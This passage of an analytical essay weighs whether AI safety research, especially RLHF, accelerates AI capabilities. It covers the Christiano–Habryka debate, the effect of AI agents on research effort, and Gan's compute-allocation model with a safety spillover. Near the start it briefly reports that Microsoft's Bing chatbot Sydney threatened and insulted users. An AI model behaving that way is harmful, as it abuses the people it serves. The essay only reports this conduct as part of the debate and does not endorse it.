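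Habryka saw support for this in Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which became notorious in early 2023 for threatening and insulting users. Another commenter had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. Habryka argued that, if so, the next-best method had produced a commercially unviable product. But the chatbot could search the web, which gave users an extra way to manipulate it. It also repeated itself more than earlier models without RLHF had, which suggested that Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Habryka offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix the problem with supervised training alone, the result would still fail much worse than ChatGPT.

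They also disagreed about who counts as an independent discoverer. Christiano was confident that ChatGPT's developers would have managed without his work because their leader, John Schulman, specialised in reinforcement learning and wanted to make useful products. Habryka replied that Schulman also cared about safety, and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had persuaded him that it would speed up commercial AI. Habryka wanted examples of teams with no connection to Christiano or OpenAI. This disagreement corresponds to the difference between four rival teams and one in the earlier example.

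Later methods that rely on AI judges or automatic checks show that developers can now do without much of the human feedback. They are weaker evidence about whether developers could have done so in 2022, because the methods' inventors had already seen RLHF succeed.

Christiano's position seems stronger on the date of powerful AI, because RLHF could have had a large direct effect on that date only if it would otherwise have remained undiscovered for years. Habryka's seems stronger on the date of the first successful chatbot, since no other company had a comparable product ready to release widely. His larger figure for powerful AI depends on the race between companies, which neither man tried to measure. Habryka was also more worried about the number of companies in the race than about the weeks lost, and a calculation of calendar time doesn't include that number.

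### Whether a small field must have a small effect

Christiano also argued more generally that if 10 percent of AI researchers worked on safety without worrying about their effect on capabilities, he would expect them to speed up overall progress by less than 1 percent. Even adding 10 percent more capabilities researchers might speed it up by only 3 percent, because they would duplicate one another's work and share the same compute. Safety researchers should have less effect than that, since they aren't trying to speed up progress. A steady 1 percent speedup over ten years would bring powerful AI forward by about five weeks.

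A reader replied that some of the most valuable ideas in AI come from people concerned about safety, who think more than most about what very advanced AI might look like and so may come up with more unusual designs. The reader gave RLHF as an example and predicted that interpretability would become another, citing the H3 architecture.

A field's share of researchers is a poor guide to its share of progress if a few ideas account for much of that progress. Suppose ten equally important ideas produce half of all progress and thousands of small ones produce the rest. A field with 2 percent of the researchers would contribute 2 percent of the progress on average. But if it produced one of the ten big ideas, it would contribute 5 percent from that idea and 1 percent from the small ones, for a total of 6 percent, three times its expected share.

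But contributing a share of the ideas doesn't necessarily speed up capabilities by as much, because the more valuable an idea is, the more reason others have to look for it, and the sooner they should find it. Against this, Habryka recalled people arguing before ChatGPT that if a lack of RLHF were holding back commercial products, more capabilities researchers would already be working on it. If he remembered correctly, they were wrong, and a valuable idea can go neglected for some time.

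Christiano doubted that clever ideas were the main source of progress. He thought AI researchers consistently overvalue them compared with spending more on larger models. He wrote that if people concerned about safety had accelerated capabilities, they had done so almost entirely by correcting this mistake sooner, especially by training GPT-3. Training GPT-3 was a deliberate attempt to advance capabilities, so a study that sorts research by its aims would not count it as alignment research, even if the researchers were concerned about safety.

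The size of the field is a reasonable basis for guessing the effect of a typical alignment project. It doesn't set an upper limit on the effect of the whole field, which may depend on one or two exceptional ideas.

### When AI agents do the research

Counting researchers also makes less sense once AI agents do much of the work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Until June, the agents' total running time had been less than the human working time.

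Suppose a laboratory has 100 safety researchers and 900 capabilities researchers, so safety has 10 percent of the staff. If each safety researcher uses one agent and each capabilities researcher uses four, and an agent's workday counts the same as a person's, safety has 4.3 percent of the total effort. An agent's workday may be worth much more or less than a person's, depending on the task. OpenAI warns that the overall pace of progress will probably increase less than measures like these.

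A company's headcount can fall while its research effort rises, because it may need fewer researchers once AI does more of the research. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest tracking headcount alongside how companies divide their compute and what share of research spending goes to compute rather than people.

To convert extra labour into time, a researcher also needs to know how much that labour speeds up progress. The best attempt to measure this from inside a company is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate of the new pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the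 old one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share falls below half after accounting for the extra compute that Anthropic gave its researchers. He uses a model in which

progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

up to a constant. With compute fixed, doubling the pace of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that it would take researchers working about five times as fast, and disputes an estimate by Anthropic that implies a figure closer to forty. Tadepalli's formula also implies that 10 percent more labour speeds up progress by 5.4 percent, nearly twice Christiano's 3 percent. Estimates of alignment research's effect on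 capabilities inherit this uncertainty, even if its contribution to the labour is known exactly.

### The spillover in Gan's model

Gan measures effort in compute instead of people. In his model, a laboratory starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. At those shares, the laboratory takes 18 months to get from AI that can automate coding to AI that outperforms top human experts.

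In the version with a spillover, the pace of capability research is multiplied by

m = √[(x + 0.2s) / (x₀ + 0.2s₀)]

where x and s are the shares of compute in capability and safety research, and x₀ and s₀ are their starting values. Each unit of safety compute therefore advances capability as much as a fifth of a unit of capability compute. The square root means that extra compute has diminishing returns.

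If the laboratory moves 10 percent of its compute from customers to safety research, it still takes 18 months to finish without a spillover. With a spillover, m is √(0.53 / 0.51), or 1.019, and Gan's equations imply that the laboratory finishes about a week sooner. If the 10 percent comes from capability research instead, the laboratory finishes 1.3 months later without a spillover and 1.0 month later with one.

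The spillover has a larger effect on what a regulator should do. Gan's regulator wants to minimise the chance of a catastrophe while limiting how much service customers lose. Her regret is the extra risk of catastrophe, in percentage points, from setting the shares before she knows how safety research works.

In his main scenario, a rule that puts 14.5 percent of compute into safety has zero regret in all ten cases without a spillover. Its regret is 5.44 points when a spillover is the only change, and 5.90 points in the worst case. Telling the regulator whether there is a spillover would eliminate the worst-case regret, but telling her whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it.

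Most of this regret comes from a missed chance to reduce risk, rather than from the added danger of faster progress. Under the same rule, the spillover raises the risk of catastrophe only from 58.05 to 58.68 percent. But it also gives customers better models sooner, so they lose less from the rule. In this model, a regulator who knew this could move more compute from customers to safety and reduce the risk to about 53 percent. These risk figures come from a scenario that assumes a 75 percent initial chance of catastrophe, so they don't estimate the real danger.

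Gan gives no source for the value of 0.2. It is compatible with Christiano's guesses, which imply that safety researchers speed up progress less than a third as much as the same number of capabilities researchers. But those guesses are not measurements either, so the agreement is not much evidence. Moving 10 percent of compute from customers to safety would make capabilities arrive about two days sooner if the value were 0.05, and about 15 days sooner if it were 0.5.

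The model also covers only one laboratory, so it leaves out what rivals learn from published safety research and any investment that the research attracts. It also assumes that all safety research has the same spillover. Spillover would probably be much higher for a laboratory that spent its safety compute on RLHF for programming than for one that spent it on anomaly detection, and an estimate of 0.2 could be badly wrong for both.
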